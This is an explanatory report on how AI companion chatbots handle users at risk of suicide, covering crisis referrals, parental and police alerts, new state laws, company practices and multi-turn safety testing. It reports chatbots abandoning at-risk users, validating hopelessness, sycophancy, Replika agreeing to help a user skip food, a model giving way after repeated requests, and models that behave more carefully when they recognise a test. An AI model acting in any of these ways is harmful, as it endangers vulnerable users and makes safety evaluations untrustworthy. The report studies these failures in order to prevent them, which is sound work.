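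A user may have turned to the chatbot because nobody else was awake, or because he was afraid to call a crisis line. If it stops replying when he admits that he wants to die, he may conclude that he was right not to tell anyone. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that abandoning a user like this may itself be harmful. Models may do this even when no rule requires it. In a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues, the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite more conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk.

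The case for continuing the conversation is stronger than the case for ending it, provided the chatbot changes how it responds. It should drop any character it is playing, stop proposing new topics and keep returning to who could help. The operator can also switch to a more reliable model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in September 2025 that its slower "thinking" model followed safety guidelines more consistently.

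In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed worried that teenagers might go elsewhere if a chatbot flatly refused them.

### Whether people follow a referral

Crisis lines probably help many of the people who reach them. In 2007, Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported that suicidal callers to American crisis lines were less suicidal by the end of the call, and that their hopelessness kept falling over the next few weeks. The study had no comparison group, and some callers would have felt better anyway.

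Publicity for a crisis line may also save lives. In 2017, the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who finds help, and used the national crisis line's number as its title. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated in 2021 that calls rose by about 7% and suicides fell by about 5.5% during the 34 days when the song got the most attention. A banner that shows only a number, without a story of someone getting better, may not have the same effect.

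The most relevant trial comes from Koko, an online peer-support service. In 2019, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported on a short automated exchange that addressed people's reasons for not using crisis services. Users who received it were 23% more likely to say later that they had used a crisis service than users who received an ordinary referral. If 20 of every 100 users would normally follow a referral, a 23% increase would bring the total to about 25. That would be a worthwhile gain from a few extra messages, but about 75 users would still not have used a crisis service.

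How the referral happens also matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which teenagers with depression or anxiety were more likely to engage with care after a *warm handoff*, where one professional introduces the patient directly to the next, than after an electronic referral. The clinic had mental health staff on site, and families who accepted an introduction may have already been more interested in treatment. A chatbot that opens a text conversation with a counsellor, and offers to pass on a summary the user has approved, would come closer to a warm handoff than one that displays a phone number.

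No major chatbot company appears to have published the share of users who contact a crisis line after a chatbot refers them to one. The yearly reports that California will require count every referral issued, even those that users ignore. An operator could record how many people press the button to contact a crisis line and ask them the next day whether they reached anyone. It should treat the button count as a minimum, because some people will call from another phone.

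### What has to work on launch day

The operator's software should supply crisis numbers from a list that staff maintain, because a model may repeat numbers that no longer work. The National Eating Disorders Association closed its American helpline in 2023, but the number still appears on many older web pages of the kind that models learn from. Staff should regularly call every number and check when each line is open, because the chatbot needs something else to offer when a country's line is closed.

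Anthropic gets the contacts in Claude's crisis banner from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified directory of services in more than 170 countries. Buying such a list is sensible for a small operator, but the operator still has to work out which country a user is in. A Polish student in Ireland, for example, may need an Irish number and a counsellor who speaks Polish.

Connecting users directly to a crisis service requires an agreement with that service. If a tenth of the 1.35 million ChatGPT users in NPR's weekly estimate accepted an offer to talk to a counsellor, crisis lines around the world would receive 135,000 more conversations a week. Many of these lines depend on volunteers or public money, so a company that sends them so many people should help pay for the counsellors.

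Human review needs enough people for the busiest hours, not just for the average hour. The previous section's example left reviewers about 1,715 alerts a week, or 245 a day. Suppose 40% of them arrive between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., or about 24 an hour. If three reviewers each handle six an hour, 26 cases will be waiting by 2 a.m., and the newest will wait nearly an hour and a half. With a fourth reviewer, that shift could almost keep up, and adding that person would help more than adding three at noon.

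An operator may not know where a user is, since an IP address often identifies only a city. American emergency calls go to a centre near the caller, so an employee in San Francisco who dials 911 about a user in Ohio will reach the wrong centre. The protocol should cover how staff find the right centre and what they do when they don't have the user's street address.

### Duties in California and Oregon

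California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users of any age unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

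The act sets a low standard for the response itself, since a pop-up with a hotline number may satisfy its referral requirement. It does not specify what the chatbot should do if the user closes the pop-up and keeps writing.

Oregon's law, in force from 2027, requires providers to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide on an "additional intervention" when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, according to Tobey and colleagues. Repeatedly showing the same phone number would be hard to defend as an additional intervention. A better next step is to ask what stopped the user from calling. If she is afraid of being overheard, the chatbot can offer a text line, and if she doesn't know what to say, it can help her write the first sentence.

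SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds duties towards minors from July 2027. Under the text at CalMatters, an operator that admits minors must give them a clear and timely referral within the service. If it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child. The operator must tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
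- give the child streamlined access to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or a connection to a helpline through the child's device.

The act lets the operator choose whether to alert a linked parent, even when a threat is imminent. An operator could avoid the problems of parental alerts by relying on the helpline connection alone. However, some parents who could reach their child within seconds would not be told, so the better protocol is to connect the user to a helpline and also alert the parent whenever the alert is safe.

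An operator that knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" must also notify a parent, if practicable and if it has not already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This provision does not repeat the exception for dangerous homes. If a girl tells a chatbot that she has hurt herself and that her father beats her, the operator would have to argue that notifying him was not "practicable". The legislature should add the exception here too. Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals and parental notice, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

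### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and Meta do

OpenAI uses most of the responses in the table. ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for self-harm and shows local crisis contacts. Jackson's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (2025) described how trained staff review a teenager's conversation if automated detection flags it, and may alert a linked parent by email, text or push notification unless the parent has opted out. According to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms. Constantin noted that nobody receives the alert if the teenager has not linked a parent's account.

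OpenAI has added alerts about eating disorders. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company also notifies parents when it deactivates their child's account over violent threats.

The published test results are poor. OpenAI disputes the count in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), for the reasons given in the previous section. Testers sent many prompts from each account and one alert could cover several, so the count does not mean that the system missed 448 emergencies. The same assessment has a more useful figure, which is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute judged necessary. Referrals don't depend on linked accounts, so the slow activation that OpenAI cites can't explain those failures.

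Adults who use ChatGPT can turn on Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, and usually aim to decide in under an hour. The contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The message includes advice on how to check in with the user, but no part of the user's chat with ChatGPT.

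The design is careful, but it helps only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that ChatGPT had not mentioned the feature to the reporter, her editor or a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

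Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to choose such a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Both points support offering the feature to every adult at sign-up, when most are not in crisis. An operator could ask again every six months, since people lose touch with friends and change phone numbers.

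Anthropic's main visible response to a user in crisis is a banner in Claude that offers ways to call, text or chat with a service. The company allows only adults to use Claude, so it has not built parental alerts. It has worked with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should respond, but has not reported how often people use the banner or whether it helps them.

Character.AI introduced a pop-up in October 2024 that directs users to a crisis line when they mention self-harm or suicide. The parental reports it added in March 2025 show which characters a teenager talks to and for how long, but not what they discuss, so a parent could see that a child spent hours with one character without learning that the child was in danger. The platform's buyer will need to check that these features still work after the sale.

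In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with Meta AI. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says staff review every conversation Meta's system flags, and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. The alerts reach only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. More than 75 clinicians also reviewed Meta AI's replies to hundreds of prompts. Meta is using their advice to make the chatbot acknowledge feelings and avoid shutting down conversations too abruptly.

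Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in the previous year. Meta did not say how many of the people were in danger, how many got help or how many visits by emergency responders went wrong. It should publish those figures before extending the practice to private conversations with a chatbot.

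OpenAI took the opposite position in August 2025, saying it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are private. The next month, Sam Altman wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal minor and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was referring self-harm cases from its chatbot to the police.

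### Whether to tell a parent or the police

The argument for telling someone is that a person can help in ways a chatbot can't. A parent can stay with a child all night and take her to a doctor in the morning, but Sophie Rottenberg's parents could not help with suicidal thoughts they knew nothing about. One parent told Yu and colleagues, "I want a text right now so I can help my child". Even the experts in that study, who wanted parents involved only in a crisis, mostly counted suicidal thoughts and repeated self-harm as a crisis.

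The main objection to alerts is that people will stop confiding in the chatbot. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 therapy patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and reported in 2020 that 70% had feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Teenagers may fear their parents' reaction as much. If alerts brought timely help to 50 teenagers but made 200 others stop confiding, each of the 50 would have to benefit more than four times as much as a lost conversation would have helped for alerts to do more good than harm. Nobody has measured either number for a chatbot, so disagreements about alerts mostly come from different guesses about these effects.

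Alerting parents puts some teenagers in danger. For example, a boy may be suicidal because his parents have threatened to throw him out for being gay. Neither a classifier nor a reviewer can be sure what will happen in his home, but both may have evidence. The reviewer should look for any mention of violence or fear of a parent, and the chatbot can ask, "Would it be safe for your mum to know about this?" If he says no, the operator should connect him to a counsellor and help him think of another adult to tell, such as an aunt or a teacher. Some children will say no only to avoid trouble, so a reviewer should weigh the answer against the rest of the conversation.

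The wording of an alert can also reduce the harm. Parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study agreed that an alert should include some context and advice on how to talk to the child, but not a raw transcript. For example, a father might receive the message "Your son may be thinking about suicide. Stay with him, and ask him about it calmly." The chatbot should stay available to the boy while this happens, because he may be most distressed when he learns that his father knows.

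Police visits carry different risks, because in many places the police who answer crisis calls are armed. *Washington Post* journalists who tracked fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 found that about one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that members of minorities who face more police violence have particular reason to fear a forced rescue. Still, some people have died because nobody sent help in time, and an ambulance is plainly right for a user who has already harmed themselves.

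A crisis counsellor is usually better placed than a chatbot company to decide whether to send emergency services. The 988 service says that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve them. Gould and colleagues found in 2016 that even when counsellors judged a caller to be at imminent risk, they sent help without the caller's agreement in only about a quarter of cases. The counsellors could talk to the caller first and often agree on a safer plan. The company should therefore connect the user to a counsellor whenever there is time, and call emergency services itself only when a suicide attempt is under way or the user has stopped replying after saying that one is about to happen.

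## How to test conversations before release

How will the team test, before release, what the chatbot does over a whole conversation with someone at risk? An adequate answer includes results from a multi-turn test of the finished product, with its characters, memory and filters switched on. A multi-turn test grades entire conversations instead of single replies. The answer also includes how many conversations the team ran, who wrote the simulated users' profiles, how often clinicians agreed with the grades, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, and how failures change as conversations get longer.

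### From a written profile to a graded conversation

Suppose a team wants to know how its chatbot would respond to Daniel, an invented 17-year-old whose coach has just dropped him from the football team. He sleeps badly, hints at suicidal thoughts, and will deny them the first time anyone asks. The team can test the chatbot with him in four steps.

*Clinicians write the profile.* For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians recorded each teenager's age, history and available support, an opening message, facts to reveal later, and what a safe reply should contain. A second clinician checked that each case sounded realistic. Some profiles should describe people who are not in danger, to help show whether a chatbot treats every bad mood as an emergency. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a suicide-risk test with 100 profiles, including ten of people at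 no risk.

*A simulated user holds the conversation.* The team gives a language model Daniel's profile as its instructions. The model writes Daniel's first message, and the team's software then passes messages between it and the chatbot, usually for 10 to 30 rounds. A fixed script would stop making sense as soon as the chatbot asked something the script's writer hadn't expected.

A second language model, the judge, reads the conversation and grades the chatbot's replies against a written rubric. Narrow questions work best. The first VERA-MH judge received the whole rubric at once and returned ratings that nobody could explain. Belli and colleagues replaced this with a chain of up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific faults such as failing to ask about suicidal thoughts. Developers can now see which fault lowered the rating.

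*Experts check the judge.* Clinicians grade a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's marks. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians graded each of 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH. Agreement, corrected for chance much as in Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and their consensus. But the judge caught only 77% to 85% of what the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm, depending on which model did the judging. A report of no problems from the judge therefore doesn't prove that the conversations were safe. The team should also avoid using a model to grade itself, as Bentley and colleagues advise.

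### What single questions and the bare model leave out

In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked the model to say "I love you". It refused and explained that it had no feelings. After several more requests it said "I love you", then repeated it when the teenager asked again. A test that ended after the first refusal would have recorded a pass.

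Some faults, such as excessive praise, become visible only across many replies. Another example is answering every mention of loneliness with "I'm always here for you" and never suggesting that the user talk to someone else.

A test of the bare model misses whatever the operator has added. Anthropic runs its basic tests of replies about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies. It found that some of these replies had got worse in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than without a system prompt through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model. An operator that rents one of these models may not get the revised system prompt and has to write and test its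 own.

Single-message and multi-turn results can change differently from one model to the next. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. These company results are useful mainly for choosing a model.

### 960 simulated crises

The broadest comparison of finished products is MIRROR-Eval, released in October 2026 by a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes six profiles: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each profile had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each of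 eight product configurations, for a total of 960 conversations.

The model judge, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, making suicide sound peaceful, or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. It could flag one reply for several behaviours.

| Product | Average flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
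|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | about 17 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | about 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | about 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, against 5.0 for the general models. Without Grok 4.3, the general models' average falls to about 2.7. Even the two safest products received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations.

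Replika's average rose from 6 flags to 18 when the simulated user had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In one conversation, the widow told Replika that she was about to end her life, and it replied with a warm good-night message. The companion apps directed users to crisis help in only 17.9% of conversations at the planning stage, compared with 96.7% for the general models.

Recognising a risk was not enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still received five or more flags in most of them. A friendly character didn't help much either. At the planning stage, Character.AI's "Best Friend" received slightly more flags than its "Bully Cheerleader". In one "Best Friend" conversation, the platform's content filter interrupted at turn 18, but the character continued as before at turn 19, a fault that testing the bare model could not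 have found.

The main weakness of MIRROR-Eval is that nobody has reported how well its judge's marks match clinicians' marks on the same conversations. Six experts rated the rubric's definitions instead, and only four agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", a behaviour that accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' flags at the planning stage. Liao and colleagues revised the rubric after this feedback. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products, although Claude Sonnet 5 scored better.

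All six profiles describe people living in Singapore, and their messages include Singlish, a local variety of English that some models may handle badly. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for under-18s, so the conversations there using the 13-year-old's profile probably show what happens when the age check misses a child.

Liao and colleagues tested the products available between May and July. Companies have since replaced some of the models, so the exact scores are out of date. But the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Replika and Claude Sonnet 5.

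### Teenagers who push back

SAFE-Teen, from November 2026, covers newer models and a wider range of problems. Mock and colleagues turned 106 scenarios into 983 versions and ran 32,555 conversations with 18 model configurations. At key moments they copied a conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference between them afterward shows the effect of the teenager's answer.

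They ran every version with and without a teen-aware system prompt. It told the model that the user was 13 to 17 years old, and told it to encourage support from trusted people, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency help. The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Results for some of the newer models were:

| Model | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
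|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% |

Mock and colleagues used 22 safety criteria and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so their results don't measure how likely a conversation is to go wrong.

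The prompt worked best at stopping chatbots from doing things they should not do. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. The prompt did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots still mishandled in 52% of cases, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. A team could easily add such a prompt, see its overall score improve and miss that the most dangerous failures hadn't changed.

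Several failures became more common when the teenager pushed back. When the teenager kept pressing after a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 with it. When the teenager refused outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but by only 1.6 with it.

The saved reasoning that some models write before a reply helps explain the failures. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but didn't plan every step the rubric required, and 14% when it planned every step. Models that deliberately skipped a step usually did so because the teenager had already refused help. An operator could therefore write instructions for what to do after a refusal, such as asking what makes a crisis line hard to call, and test them with users who refuse twice.

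SAFE-Teen's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied, which is easier than judging the reply. On the 58 replies that both the judge and the majority graded, agreement was lower, at 0.66. SAFE-Teen also tested models through their APIs, so it can't show how a finished teen product with filters and parental alerts would behave.

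### Vulnerable users on Replika and Character.AI

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested paid Replika accounts through a web browser. They used nine profiles of people who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or who identified with the misogynistic "incel" online subculture. Each simulated user first had introductory conversations with the companion, because it may treat a familiar user differently from a new one. The researchers then steered the conversations through 25 risky scenarios.

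Researchers collected 1,674 pairs of messages and replies from Replika, and a judge marked 15.2% of the replies as harmful. When they repeated the test on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7%. Replika was rarely hostile, and about nine in ten of its replies supported or echoed the user. Those replies were usually harmless, but when users said they intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In one case, a user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, and Replika promised to help her stick to the plan.

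The judge found no harmful replies in conversations about active suicidal thoughts, but it marked 47% of replies in conversations about withdrawing from other people as harmful, including "You don't need anyone else." A test limited to explicit talk of suicide would have missed those replies.

The judge agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 pairs. But if 15% of those replies were harmful, a judge that marked every reply as harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. A team should always check what share of the harmful replies the judge caught, a figure Bentley and colleagues reported, as well as how often it was right overall.

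### Why scores from different tests don't match

Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports that Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies on CARE, a test of five single-message scenarios from the maker of a journalling app. But on SAFE-Teen's criteria for acute harm, its failure rate was 44% without the added prompt. Both results could be right, because the two tests asked the model to do very different things.

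| Test | What it tests | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRROR-Eval | Finished products | Harmful behaviours per conversation |
| SAFE-Teen | Models, through an API | Criteria failed in the worst version of a scenario |
| Juneja and Lomidze | Finished apps | Harmful replies as a share of all replies |
| VERA-MH | Models, through an API | Conversations at each of three quality levels, in five areas |
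| CARE | Replies to single messages | Critical failures in 50 replies |

How a test counts failures can greatly change a chatbot's score. Suppose a chatbot fails a criterion in 10% of conversations, and each scenario has nine versions. If failures are independent, the chatbot will fail at least one version of a scenario 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of the time. Its failure rate would be 10% if the test counts each conversation separately, but 61% if it scores each scenario by its worst version.

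Tests also reward different kinds of behaviour. The testing company mpathic ran 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). GeekWire reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough. Which model was "safest" depends on how much a missed chance to help should count.

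VERA-MH's profiles are also public, which lets anyone inspect the test but also lets a company adjust its product until it scores well with those 100 simulated users. Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, describes improving its own product to a score of 82 this way. That is a reasonable use of a test, but the score becomes a weaker guide to how the product will respond to users who don't resemble the profiles. An operator should keep some test profiles that its developers never see.

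The fairest comparison is between two versions of the same product, tested with the same profiles and the same judge. A full VERA-MH run of 200 conversations costs about $220, so even a small operator can afford to repeat a similar test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the memory.

### How little a clean result proves

If a product fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* tests pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, at least one test would probably have failed. For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

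| Tests with no failures | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A product that passes 3,000 tests could still fail once in every 1,000 conversations, which would be 1,000 failures a day if it handled a million conversations daily. Grok 4.7's 50 clean replies on CARE are compatible with a failure rate of 6%.

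The limit in the table applies only to conversations similar to those tested. If all 3,000 tests were suicidal crises, it applies only to such crises. If 1,500 of the day's million conversations are such crises, the limit is one or two failures a day among them, and the tests provide almost no evidence about the other 998,500.

Repeating the same profiles weakens the result. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 100 profiles with 30 conversations each. If *r* measures how alike the results for one profile are, from 0 to 1, the tests give about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 29*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.2 that is 441, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. Adding new profiles usually helps more than running more conversations with existing ones.

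If the judge catches only 80% of failures, n tests with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is probably below 3/(0.8*n), or 1 in 800 after 3,000 tests. At VERA-MH's cost of roughly $1.10 per conversation, 3,000 tests would cost about $3,300 and 300,000 about $330,000. A big company could afford the larger sum, but nobody could write enough different user profiles to make 300,000 tests independent. For the rarest failures, a team will have to rely on its filters and on monitoring after launch.

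### Failure over long conversations

A small chance of failure in each reply adds up. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

In practice, failures aren't independent, because some conversations are far riskier than others. If a tenth of conversations had a 5% chance of a harmful reply at each turn and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.5% per reply. Only about 9% of all 50-reply conversations would include a harmful reply, but 92% of those in the risky tenth would.

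Failures lead to more failures. For example, once a character has agreed that a user's family would be happier without him, its next reply builds on that agreement. A good multi-turn test therefore records what happens after the first failure, because a chatbot that corrects itself in the next reply is less dangerous than one that develops the idea for an hour.

Failures may also become more likely as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged this about ChatGPT in 2025, and Mock and colleagues cite research in which models became worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation went on. If the risk were 0.1% per reply for the first 20 replies and 1% after that, about 2% of 20-reply test conversations would contain at least one failure, compared with about 84% of conversations with 200 replies.

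These tests are all far shorter than the months of conversation in the lawsuits. MIRROR-Eval stopped at 20 turns because most pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth, though this may partly reflect the simulator running out of new material. VERA-MH allows up to 30 turns but treats each conversation separately, so it can't find faults in persistent memory.

A team can test whether conversation length changes how the chatbot responds to a warning sign by inserting the same sign at message 5, message 50 and message 500 of otherwise ordinary conversations. The version being released should generate the chatbot's earlier replies in these conversations, because replies from a safer model might make it respond more safely than it otherwise would. The team should also end some conversations and open new ones the next day, to see whether what a user said on Monday still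 affects the reply on Tuesday.

### Simulated users and real ones

The early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several neat paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then instructed them to write as the person in their profile would, and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. After that, many left in apparent frustration, which is more realistic.

Simulators still have trouble producing users who hold things back. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the user's profile only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5 and found the users repetitive. If a user who is supposed to hint says outright that he wants to die, the test becomes too easy. Before relying on the results, the team should check that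 users meant to be reticent didn't disclose too much.

Other checks are weaker evidence that simulated users are realistic than they seem. Juneja and Lomidze had their simulated users fill in standard questionnaires, and the depressed ones scored as severely depressed. But a language model's training data probably included text about the questionnaires, so it can give the right answers without talking like a depressed person. SAFE-Teen's clinicians mostly found its simulated teenagers realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them. Teenagers could safely help by reading a few harmless conversations and marking anything nobody their age would write.

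VERA-MH's results are also limited because it works only in English and its profiles mainly reflect life in the United States. Belli and colleagues left race out of the profiles because models tend to portray racial stereotypes. This avoids the stereotyping, but it also means the test can't detect whether a chatbot treats some racial groups worse.

### Models that notice the test

A model may be more careful when a conversation looks like a test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they tested could tell test material from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. The study did not cover companion chatbots, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. But a model may well recognise a test if the simulated user mentions three textbook warning signs in perfect English.

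A team can check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running the same user profile twice, once in tidy prose and once with typos, changes of subject and a long argument about a video game. If the tidy version gets safer replies, the test results probably make the model look safer than it is. If the model's reasoning is saved, the team can search it for remarks about being tested. After launch, the team can have the judge that graded the test conversations also grade real ones from users who have agreed to this. A much higher failure rate in the real conversations would be a reason to distrust the test.

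### Testing on people at risk

No team should ask suicidal people to talk to an untested companion to see whether it makes them worse. Having actors or staff play suicidal users is slow and expensive, and Belli and colleagues also consider it ethically doubtful. Simulated users avoid these problems, which is the best argument for using them despite their faults.

If a team tests only with simulations, the first people in crisis to use the product will be customers. The team could also ask volunteers who have recovered from a suicidal crisis to review conversations, with support available to them. Once the product does well in simulation, the team could run a small trial with consenting adults, an independent ethics review and a clinician on call. The trial should exclude anyone in immediate danger, although this means the team will learn little about how the product treats them.

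The people who grade the conversations also need protection, because hundreds of conversations about suicide are hard to read even when the users are invented. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians had access to mental health support, and Juneja and Lomidze let team members rotate away from distressing scenarios.

A test of a finished product can also reach real people by accident. If Daniel's messages trigger human review or a handoff to a crisis line, a counsellor may spend twenty minutes talking to a language model while a real person waits. Before the first conversation, the team should redirect every alert and handoff to a test address, then arrange with the crisis service to check that the real connection works.

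## How the decision to release is made

Who decides that the product is fit for release, and on what evidence? An adequate answer lists the test results a version must achieve, which the team set before testing. It names a person who can refuse the release and includes a written record of the risks that person accepted. It also describes a limited first release and the conditions under which the operator will withdraw the version.

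### Fixing the thresholds before the tests

Release thresholds for a product that admits both adults and teenagers might look like this:

| What the team measures | Release only if |
|---|---|
| Replies that encourage suicide or self-harm | None appear in 3,000 varied test conversations |
| Crisis referrals that clinicians judge necessary | The chatbot misses at most 2%, in every language |
| Replies to "I should go" | At most 1% use guilt or a hook |
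| Minors who end up in the adult version | At most 5%, after appeals |
| Sad or awkward messages that break no rule | The chatbot needlessly refuses at most 3% |

These numbers are examples. Neither the FTC's order nor California's SB 1119 sets any, so each team has to choose its own, preferably by working out how many people a number would affect. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a product's million weekly users were at risk of suicide. If each has one conversation that week that calls for a referral, a 2% limit would allow 30 missed referrals. Testers found that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four, and at that rate the product would miss over 375.

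A version should be released only if it meets every threshold. If the team averaged the results, a high score for polite goodbyes could offset a low score for replies to suicidal users.

The team needs to set the pass thresholds early because people easily find reasons to excuse a disappointing result, especially after the company has announced a launch date. Repeating a failed test can also let a chatbot pass when it shouldn't. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 2% of conversations, and the threshold is no failures in 100 conversations. It will pass by luck 13% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13. If the team makes a trivial edit after each failure and allows up to five attempts, the chance of passing rises to 51%. The team should record every attempt, and after a failure it should use new conversations and a larger sample.

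Developers can set a release threshold without choosing an absolute failure rate by requiring each update to be no worse than an earlier version. Using the same earlier version for every comparison keeps the failure rate from rising with each release. If each of ten updates is instead compared with the one before it and allowed 5% more failures, the tenth could fail 63% more often than the original.

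### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after running several kinds of checks, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

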